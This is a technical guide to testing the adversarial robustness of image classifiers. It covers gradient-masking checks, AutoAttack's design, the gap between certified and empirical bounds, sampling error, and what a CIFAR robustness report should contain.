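Running the network in training mode can have the same effect as a randomised defence, because dropout and batch normalisation make the scores for the same image vary. It may also update the stored batch-normalisation averages, so the attack changes the network being tested. The tester can check for this by classifying the same clean images twice, in different batches. A deterministic network in evaluation mode should give the same scores both times, apart from tiny rounding differences.

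Missing gradients are another common fault. If the code disconnects the image from the loss, some software raises an error, but a wrapper may replace the missing gradient with zeros, which leaves the attacked images identical to the clean ones. Counting zero gradient entries on ten correctly classified images takes seconds and detects both this fault and a saturated softmax.

An iterative attack may also find an adversarial image and then discard it. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks returned the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the network. When they reran the original k-winners-take-all test, PGD found and discarded a successful adversarial image for 23% of the test images. The fix is to keep whichever image, from any step, was worst for the network.

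They reran the published tests of several defences on 100 images each and then corrected the attacks. All the networks classify CIFAR-10 images except the distilled one, which classifies handwritten digits.

| Defence | Why the original attack failed | Accuracy in original test | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Saturated softmax | 95% | 1% |
| Random image transformations | Random gradients | 32% | 0% |
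| k-winners-take-all | Rough loss surface | 67% | 9% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | Too few steps | 48% | 0% |
| Detector of unstable predictions | Steps in proportion to a tiny gradient | 77% | 1% |

The ensemble's original test used ten steps of 0.003 with a budget of 0.031, so the steps added up to slightly less than the budget. The detector's test left out the sign function, so its steps were as small as the gradients.

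Faults can also make a network look worse than it is. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report gave incorrect results because the code ran several attacks in sequence and measured ε from the previous attack's output instead of the original image, so the perturbations could reach ten times the allowed size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now save the final images and use a separate script to check them against the original data and the original defence. That script should also check that the perturbations stay within ε, since low accuracy under larger perturbations doesn't show that the network is weak at ε.

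### The checks, in order

Before running a full attack, the tester should check that the gradients on a few images are neither zero nor random, as described above. The five comparisons below are based on warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed in 2018. Carlini and colleagues gave similar advice in 2019.

1. Compare FGSM with iterative FGSM at the same ε. The iterative attack should leave lower accuracy. If it doesn't, its path may be too short, or the gradients near the image may be misleading.
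2. Compare white-box with black-box attacks. An attacker who has the gradients should do better. If a transfer or query attack finds more errors, the white-box attack is missing some.
3. Double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. If it keeps falling, the current figure is too high.
4. Raise ε to 128, which is enough to turn every image the same grey. Accuracy should fall to chance or below. If it stays higher, the attack has failed.
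5. Try many random perturbations on the images that survived the attack. If noise within the budget fools a deterministic network, the gradient attack has missed an easy error.

A failed check gives the tester a reason to change the attack, but it doesn't measure the model's robustness. The tester can switch to a loss computed from raw scores, average the gradients, approximate any non-differentiable part, or add a query attack, and then repeat the checks.

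### Masked networks that pass and sound ones that fail

FGSM-trained networks often pass the check that iterative attacks are stronger than one-step attacks, because PGD lowers their accuracy much more than FGSM does. This gap shows that accuracy under FGSM overstates their robustness. Accuracy under PGD may also be well above robust accuracy, since a stronger attack may exist.

Comparing white-box and black-box attacks has worked as a check in some cases but not in others. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein attacked at ε = 8 or very close to it. They used PGD with 100 steps and five restarts, and Square Attack, a query attack that changes square patches at random and uses no gradients.

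| Network | PGD, steps of ε/4 | PGD, steps of 2ε | PGD, raw-score loss, steps of ε/4 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained | 44.8 | 46.5 | 45.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Saturated softmax | 78.9 | 78.9 | 40.3 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| New loss in place of cross-entropy | 85.7 | 85.7 | 0.5 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| k-winners-take-all | 36.0 | 34.2 | 35.5 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Hidden-space defence | 13.8 | 4.4 | 14.8 | 33.9 | 0.3 |

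Square Attack lowers accuracy more than ordinary PGD on the three networks in the middle rows, so the check flags them. It lowers accuracy less than PGD on the hidden-space defence, which therefore passes the check despite having almost no robust accuracy. The check can also mislead by flagging a network whose measured accuracy is nearly correct. Mądry and colleagues' wide ordinary network had lower accuracy under transfer attack than under white-box PGD, but 20 steps of white-box PGD had already reduced its accuracy to 3.5%, so PGD had overstated its robustness by at most 3.5 percentage points.

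More steps don't help when the gradient is zero. The saturated network passes the doubling test because its accuracy stays level from the start. Pintor and colleagues automate this test by checking whether the best loss improved by at least 1% of its total range in the last ten steps. The distilled network also passed that version, because its loss didn't improve at all.

The check with a very large ε can flag networks whose measured accuracy is nearly correct. Pintor and colleagues removed the limit on ε and attacked ten images on each of six published robust networks. The attack failed on at least two images per network, and they concluded that the published evaluations were unreliable. It failed on three or four images for one of the six, a CIFAR-10 network trained with extra unlabelled images. AutoAttack had lowered that network's reported accuracy only from 62.5% to 59.5%. An attack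 that gets stuck far from the image may therefore still find most of the errors within eight levels of it.

Gradients can also seem usable when a defence is masking them. "Ensemble everything everywhere" masked its gradients at ε = 8, even though attacks with no limit on the perturbation could turn a blank image into something with cat-like features, which suggested that the gradients were usable.

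Random noise is the weakest check because it usually raises the loss far less than FGSM does and can miss damaging perturbations that a gradient attack finds immediately. If the network is randomised, its own randomness may also cause errors under noise, so the tester should classify each image several times with and without the noise.

A network can pass all five checks and still be less robust than it appears. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied a defence that adds learned noise to the weights during adversarial training. Its developers had reported that it passed the list. Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 4. Accuracy under ten-step PGD was 50.9% without the noise and 60.6% with it. When the attack averaged 25 gradients per step, the noisy network's accuracy fell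 to 44.5%, below the 50.9% reached without noise, so the noise had made the network less robust. They recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the list, but warn that it won't catch every case.

Another check tests the attack itself. Zimmermann and colleagues proposed replacing the network's last layer and retraining it so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. An attack that fails on this altered network is too weak. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on the original evaluation of "ensemble everything everywhere", and the attack passed on only 60% of the images. That pass rate is a clear reason to distrust the evaluation, although even a pass on every image would not guarantee success against the original last layer.

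### The hidden-space defence

In *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) added a training loss to keep the classes far apart inside the network. At several depths of a ResNet-110, the loss pulls each image's internal representation towards a learned centre for its class and pushes it away from the centres of the other classes. They argued that an attacker cannot move an image from one class to another if the representations of different classes never overlap within the perturbation budget.

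The tests used a budget of 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale, slightly below 8/255. The black-box images came from an ordinary VGG-19, an older network design. The accuracies below are in per cent.

| Network | Clean | White-box FGSM | White-box PGD | Black-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5 | 67.7 | 27.2 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-10, with PGD training | 91.9 | 74.9 | 46.7 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 56.9 | 25.9 | 62.8 |
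| CIFAR-100, with PGD training | 68.3 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 66.7 |

Mustafa and colleagues gave three reasons to rule out gradient masking: PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM did, white-box attacks lowered it more than black-box ones, and accuracy fell to zero as ε grew. When they also attacked the full training loss, including the part with the class centres, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under PGD fell only from 46.7% to 44.8%.

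The black-box comparison was too easy to pass because an ordinary network is often a poor source of attack images against an adversarially trained target, and the two networks here also had different designs. In a separate transfer test on CIFAR-10, images from a PGD-trained source lowered the defence's accuracy to 71.7%, compared with 88.8% for images from the VGG-19. The 71.7% is still well above the white-box figure, but outperforming a weak transfer attack is little evidence that the white-box attack is strong.

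The white-box attack was weak. It took ten steps of ε/10 from a random start, so about half the pixel values could not move far enough to reach the correct edge of the budget. Another warning sign was that the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 28 points lower under PGD than under FGSM. That gap was about 10 points for Mądry and colleagues' wide PGD-trained network and 29 for their ordinarily trained one.

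In 2020, Croce and Hein tested a published CIFAR-10 classifier at ε = 8. Its clean accuracy was 89.2%, and its previously reported accuracy under attack was 32.3%. PGD with the same step size of ε/10, but with 100 steps and five restarts, reduced accuracy to 17.0%. Increasing the step size to 2ε reduced it to 4.4%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 0.28%, or 28 of the 10,000 test images. PGD with a different step size would therefore have exposed most of the problem.

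Croce and Hein did not test the CIFAR-100 version. Its 36.1% accuracy under attack was measured with the same ten short steps, so it is not good evidence of robustness. A new test should start with a longer path, several step sizes and a loss computed on the raw scores.

### Automated checks

Pintor and colleagues' software checks the gradients before the attack starts. To detect noisy gradients, it measures the loss at 100 random points very close to each image and raises a warning if the loss differs from its original value by at least 10% on average. The average variation was 41% for k-winners-take-all and 100% for random transformations, but at most about 3% for the other networks, so the exact threshold makes little difference. The saturated network showed no variation, but a separate test for zero gradients flagged it.

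Auto-ART, an open-source testing framework from 2026, tries to detect masking before the tester pays for a full set of attacks. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, combines three signals and flags a network if at least two exceed their thresholds:

- an average gradient length, measured in the L2 norm, above 0.1
- a discrepancy between white-box and black-box results above 0.15
- a sensitivity of the gradient to small random noise above 0.1

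The full pre-screening step detected 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients (92%). Without the gradient-length signal it detected 67%, and without the white-box and black-box comparison it detected 83%. The gradient calculation took between 0.8 and 3.1 seconds per network.

Talluri chose the gradient threshold to reach the 92% rate on the same 12 configurations, so the figure is not an independent result. The paper's abstract also describes it as the share of flagged configurations that were really masked, which is a different quantity and would require counting false alarms on sound networks. Talluri tuned the thresholds on CIFAR-10 and warns that other datasets may need new ones, so a tester using CIFAR-100 should recalibrate first.

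The main signal is a long gradient, so it also misses an important kind of masking, in which a saturated softmax makes the gradient vanish. Because the rule requires two signals, it could fail to flag such a network even when the comparison between white-box and black-box attacks indicates masking.

False alarms are also likely. In a test of ten public CIFAR-10 networks, the gradient signal flagged two. One, with a value of 0.14, was the network that Wong, Rice and Kolter trained with FGSM from random starts. Croce and Hein's results give little reason to suspect this network, since PGD left it with 45.9% accuracy, Square Attack with 53.3% and AutoAttack with 43.2%, much the same pattern as for Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network. A flag from Auto-ART is a reason to run the slower checks, but they may still be needed without one.

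## What an accuracy figure supports and how to report it

Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack can miss errors even when it has passed every check for gradient masking. High accuracy therefore shows only that this attack found few errors. Low accuracy under a valid attack proves that the network is weak at that budget, since anyone can confirm each error by running the altered image through the network.

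*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a series of such bounds for two adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10 networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent at ε = 8.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 59.8 |
| FGSM | 65.3 | 33.9 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 58.2 | 31.5 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 55.1 | 30.6 |
| Carlini and Wagner's loss, 30 steps | 54.8 | 28.3 |
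| AutoAttack | 51.4 | 26.5 |

Every row gives a correct upper bound on robust accuracy, but only the lowest figure is worth quoting as an estimate. On CIFAR-10, the FGSM figure overstates robust accuracy by at least 13.9 points. Mądry and colleagues' wide PGD-trained network shows a similar gap, with 56.1% accuracy under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

### The worst case for each image

A tester who runs several attacks should combine them image by image, in the same way as restarts. Suppose a network gets image 1 wrong even without an attack, and two attacks at the same ε give these results:

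| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right | 60% |
| Attack B | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | 50% |
| Worst case | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | 30% |

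An attacker needs only one successful perturbation per image and can use a different attack for each, so robust accuracy on these ten images is at most 30%. The average accuracy under the two attacks, 55%, is the expected accuracy against an attacker who picks one of them at random with equal probability.

The two accuracies don't determine the worst-case accuracy. It would be 50% if attack B had fooled the network on every image that attack A did, and 20% if image 1 were the only one misclassified under both attacks. The tester therefore has to save the result for each image as well as the totals.

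The effect is smaller in practice but still matters. On one CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein measured accuracies of 59.1%, 33.6%, 31.2% and 64.2% under the four parts of AutoAttack, and 29.4% when an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all four. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares two attacks that change only a few pixels. Over all the CIFAR-10 networks tested, the better attack succeeded 455 times where the other failed, but reporting only the better attack would have left out 263 errors that only the other one found.

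### What the bound leaves out

An accuracy figure applies to one network, one set of images, one norm and one budget. One CIFAR-10 network that Scionis and colleagues tested with AutoAttack kept 67.8% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 71.1% at an L2 budget of 0.5, but only 11.3% at an L1 budget of 12. Changing the budget can also change how networks rank. When the same researchers ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks at a range of L2 budgets, 17 moved by at least five places.

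An L∞ test also doesn't measure accuracy on rotated images or images from other sources. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) tested the leaderboard's networks on other images, including blurred and noisy versions of CIFAR-10 and a newly collected test set. Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher ordinary accuracy on these images. This is a trend across many networks, so it can't replace testing a particular network on the kind of images it will be used on.

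Overall accuracy also does not show differences between classes. In the same study, accuracy under L∞ attack fell especially far for deer. A tester who cares about particular classes needs an accuracy figure for each.

### Certified lower bounds

Certification means trying to prove that no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction, rather than searching for one that causes an error. The share of images that are classified correctly and have such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, since an image without a proof may still be robust.

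Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so a tester who has both knows the range. Croce and Hein cite a handwritten-digit network with a certified accuracy of 93.32% at a budget of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. Its robust accuracy therefore lies between these figures, and only 64 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided.

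The range is usually much wider for CIFAR networks at 8/255. Certified bounds often fall far below robust accuracy, especially for networks not trained for certification, so Croce and colleagues leave them out of RobustBench. Most published CIFAR figures are therefore upper bounds without an accompanying lower bound.

This limits comparisons between networks. Scionis and colleagues propose a way to save computation when testing a new network against an established one. If a low-compute attack leaves the new network with lower accuracy at every budget than a high-compute attack leaves the old one, the tester can reject the new network, because more computation can only lower its accuracy. That is reasonable for screening, but it doesn't prove that the old network is more robust, because the old network's accuracy is also an upper bound that a better attack might lower. A proof would need a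 lower bound for the old network that is above the upper bound for the new one.

### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 to remove the settings that testers most often got wrong. It runs four attacks in a fixed order, each on the images that survived the ones before it:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss takes 100 steps from one starting point.
- Targeted APGD takes 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image.
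- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, again with nine target classes and 100 steps each.
- Square Attack sends the network up to 5,000 altered images.

APGD is PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. At ε = 8, the first steps have size 16, large enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. With 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if both the highest loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size didn't change then. After each halving, it continues from the best image found so far, so the search is wide at first and then narrows around the best image.

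Targeted APGD uses a loss that Croce and Hein call the difference of logits ratio. In its simpler, untargeted form it is

−(z_y − max_(i≠y) zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the raw score of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the true class scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 5, the loss is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the loss at −0.4 but could make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanish. The targeted form replaces the highest wrong-class score with the target's score and slightly changes the denominator. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 99 wrong classes on CIFAR-100.

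The new loss lowered accuracy more than the automatic step size did. Across 43 networks trained against L∞ attacks, the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.8%. APGD with cross-entropy left 54.0%, and APGD with the untargeted form of the new loss left 48.5%.

The four parts also compensate for one another's failures. Croce and Hein compared each network's accuracy under each part with its accuracy under the strongest part. The gap was never more than 12 points for targeted APGD, but it reached 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack, and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy. A tester who had used only APGD with cross-entropy would have badly overestimated the robustness of at least one network.

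AutoAttack takes far more computation than FGSM, which needs two passes per image. On the CIFAR-10 network with 67.8% accuracy, Scionis and colleagues counted an average of 6,691 forward and backward passes per image. AutoAttack needs far fewer passes on weak networks, because it stops attacking an image once an attack succeeds, and on these networks most images are misclassified early. It needed only 192 passes per image on a network whose accuracy fell to zero.

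### How far AutoAttack lowered published figures

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that don't use randomness and found lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. Accuracy was more than 10 points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from a test with 200 steps and 180 restarts.

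Their main results include 28 CIFAR-10 networks tested at an L∞ budget of 8/255 or 0.031. Accuracy fell by a median of about four points. Eighteen networks changed by less than six points, and the other ten lost between 11 and 40. Most of the original figures were therefore slightly too high, and about a third were far too high.

The errors also changed the ranking. The two highest published accuracies, 68.7% and 66.9%, fell to 36.5% and 26.9%, both below the 44.0% of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network.

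The accuracy of the two CIFAR-100 networks in the comparison fell from a reported 33.5% to 28.4% and from a reported 28.1% to 19.0%. The second drop is about nine points, or about a third of the reported accuracy. Some of the original papers tested only a subset of the images, so part of each difference may be due to sampling.

AutoAttack remains the common test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool used by RobustBench, which runs it independently of a network's developers.

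### Limits of AutoAttack and attacks fitted to a defence

AutoAttack gives no estimate of how many errors it missed. Scionis and colleagues looked for missed errors by building larger sets of attacks and allowing up to 12,000 passes per image. On their 20 CIFAR-10 networks at an L∞ budget of 8/255, the larger sets never lowered accuracy more than 0.2 points below AutoAttack's figure, and on several networks they left it slightly higher. This is good evidence that AutoAttack finds nearly all the errors that attacks of this kind can find. But all the attacks in the larger sets follow gradients, and one of the main ones is a modified APGD, so they could miss the same errors as AutoAttack.

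AutoAttack is also too strong to rank classifiers trained without adversarial training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack left nearly all such networks below 10% accuracy, and used a milder test to compare them. Another option is to run AutoAttack at smaller budgets. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports accuracy at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

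The same paper argues that masked gradients are unlikely to inflate its results, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack. Square Attack does make this less likely, but the attack fitted to "ensemble everything everywhere" showed that it doesn't rule masking out.

RobustBench deals with this problem partly by excluding the hardest cases. It does not accept networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks with random components, or networks that solve an optimisation problem for each image they classify. AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the three gradient attacks. The k-winners-take-all network set off this warning, and Croce and colleagues lowered its accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4% by running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one.

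According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), Carlini and colleagues recommended in 2019 adapting attacks to the defence, using a diverse set of attacks, and checking that they have converged. AutoAttack helps with diversity and convergence, but it isn't adapted to the defence because its settings are the same for every network.

The defence in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) shows what adapting an attack involves. It replaces the last layer of an adversarially trained network with one that measures how close an image's internal representation is to each class's centre. The centres depend partly on the original layer's predictions for the current batch of images, so a tiny change to an image can flip a prediction and move a centre abruptly, which makes the gradients unreliable.

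Wang therefore computed the attack images on two substitutes, the original network and a smoothed version of the new layer, and tested them on the real defence. Square Attack provided a further check. The label for an image can also depend on which other images are in the batch, so results for such a network should state the batch size and how the tester chose the batches.

### Where CIFAR results stand

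*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) summarised the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with accuracy under attack measured by AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 98 | 38 |
| Average clean accuracy | 87.5 | 66.6 |
| Average accuracy under attack | 53.4 | 32.1 |
| Most robust network, clean accuracy | 93.6 | 75.1 |
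| Most robust network, accuracy under attack | 75.3 | 44.8 |

The highest CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack is 64% in the study's plot captions, which contradicts the 75.28% in its results. The averages describe networks that researchers chose to submit, so they are a rough guide to typical published results, not a target.

The most robust network on each dataset uses MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adjusts a network's internal signals after adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 network keeps 80% of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, and the CIFAR-100 network keeps 60%. The record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is almost nine points above the 66.6% reported in the 2021 edition of the RobustBench paper, but still well below the roughly 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for people at this perturbation budget.

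Bunzel mainly studies the loss of clean accuracy. The networks on the leaderboard are on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design, and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. When the comparison includes only exact matches in design, the gaps are 7.9 and 14.0 points. A results table that includes an ordinary network of the same design shows this loss directly.

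The newest network on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so its records may be out of date. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports further gains on both datasets from using an image generator's internal representations in training, as well as its images. Wang's 76.4% on CIFAR-10 comes from a reduced test, so it can't be compared directly with the leaderboard records. It used a quarter of the test images and 40 attack steps instead of 100, and left out FAB. Wang estimates that these changes raised the scores by about 0.5% compared with RobustBench. The fair comparison is with the 74.1% that the same network scored in the reduced test before the change of layer.

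Comparisons with the record should also account for network size and training data. About a quarter of the leaderboard's networks for each dataset used extra training images, which Croce and colleagues say gives a clear advantage. The WideResNet-34-10 with 51.4% accuracy is far below the CIFAR-10 record, but that record was set by a much larger network, a WideResNet-94-16, so the gap can't show which training method is better.

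### Sampling error

If a network classifies a share p of n images correctly, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table gives its value at 50% accuracy.

| Test images | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 49% to 51% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 47% to 53% |
| 100 | 5 points | 40% to 60% |

The standard error is slightly smaller when accuracy is away from 50%. At 75% accuracy on 10,000 images, it is 0.43 points. The formula fails if a network gets none of 100 images right, because it gives a standard error of zero even though the network's accuracy on similar images could still be as high as about 3%.

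A sample of 100 images is enough to show that a claimed accuracy of 60% is false when the true accuracy is near 10%, but it is too small to distinguish 50% from 55%. Accuracy on a single CIFAR-100 class is just as uncertain, because the test set has only 100 images per class.

Testing two networks on the same images allows a more precise comparison, because the tester can ignore the images on which they agree. Suppose network A scores 52% and network B 50% on 1,000 images. If the results are treated as separate samples, the two-point difference has a standard error of 2.2 points and could easily be chance. But suppose the networks disagree on only 60 images, with A right on 40 and B right on 20. If they were equally robust, the difference of 20 images would have a standard error of √60, or about 7.7, and a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 100 tests. If they disagreed on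 300 images, split 160 to 140, the same two-point difference could easily be chance.

The same method works for comparing attacks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* applies it to the 455 cases where only one attack succeeded and the 263 where only the other did. If the two attacks were equally strong, the probability of a difference this large would be less than one in a trillion.

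The standard error covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test images. It does not include the bias from a weak attack, which always raises the measured accuracy because the attack misses some of the model's errors. In Wang's test on 2,500 images, the standard error at 75% accuracy is about 0.9 points, more than the half point that the weaker attack added. Testing more images would reduce the standard error but not this bias.

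Differences between training runs are a separate source of error and can be larger, as they were for FGSM training with a random start in Pan and Yao's benchmark. A claim about a training method therefore needs results from several networks trained with that method. This isn't necessary for a claim about a single published network.

### What to report

A results entry should let another tester repeat the attack and judge how tight the bound is. It needs:

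- the network's design, training method, extra training data and number of training runs
- clean accuracy on the same test images
- the norm, the budget and its pixel scale, with the largest change found in the saved images, which exposes unit errors
- for FGSM, the label used and any random start
- for iterative FGSM, the number of steps, step size, starting point, restarts and loss
- for transfer attacks, the source networks and their training
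- accuracy under each attack, and the worst case per image over all of them
- AutoAttack's result, any changes to its settings and any warnings it printed
- the attack fitted to the defence, or the reason for not using one
- the results of the masking checks
- the number of test images, how the tester chose them, and the standard error

The weights, code and final attacked images should be public where possible, so that readers can confirm the errors without running the attack again.

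Here is an entry for an invented CIFAR-10 network.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18, PGD-trained with ten steps of 2 at ε = 8, no extra data |
| Test | All 10,000 test images, L∞ norm, ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale; largest change in saved images: 8 |
| Clean accuracy | 82.4% |
| FGSM, true label, no random start | 57.6% |
| Iterative FGSM, cross-entropy loss, 20 steps of 2, one random start | 52.9% |
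| Iterative FGSM, raw-score loss, 100 steps of 2, five random starts | 51.0% |
| Transfer, iterative FGSM with 20 steps of 2 on a PGD-trained twin | 63.8% |
| AutoAttack, standard settings | 49.3%, no warnings |
| Worst case per image over all attacks | 49.2%, standard error 0.5 points |
| AutoAttack at ε = 2, 4 and 16 | 75.8%, 67.5% and 15.9% |
| Fitted attack | None; the network has no random parts, preprocessing or added defence |
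| Masking checks | Doubling 100 steps to 200 lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 points; 20 steps of 32 at ε = 128 leave 0%; no image has an all-zero gradient |
| Other training runs | 48.9% and 49.6% under AutoAttack |
| Claim | Robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set is at most 49.2% at an L∞ budget of 8/255; no certified lower bound |
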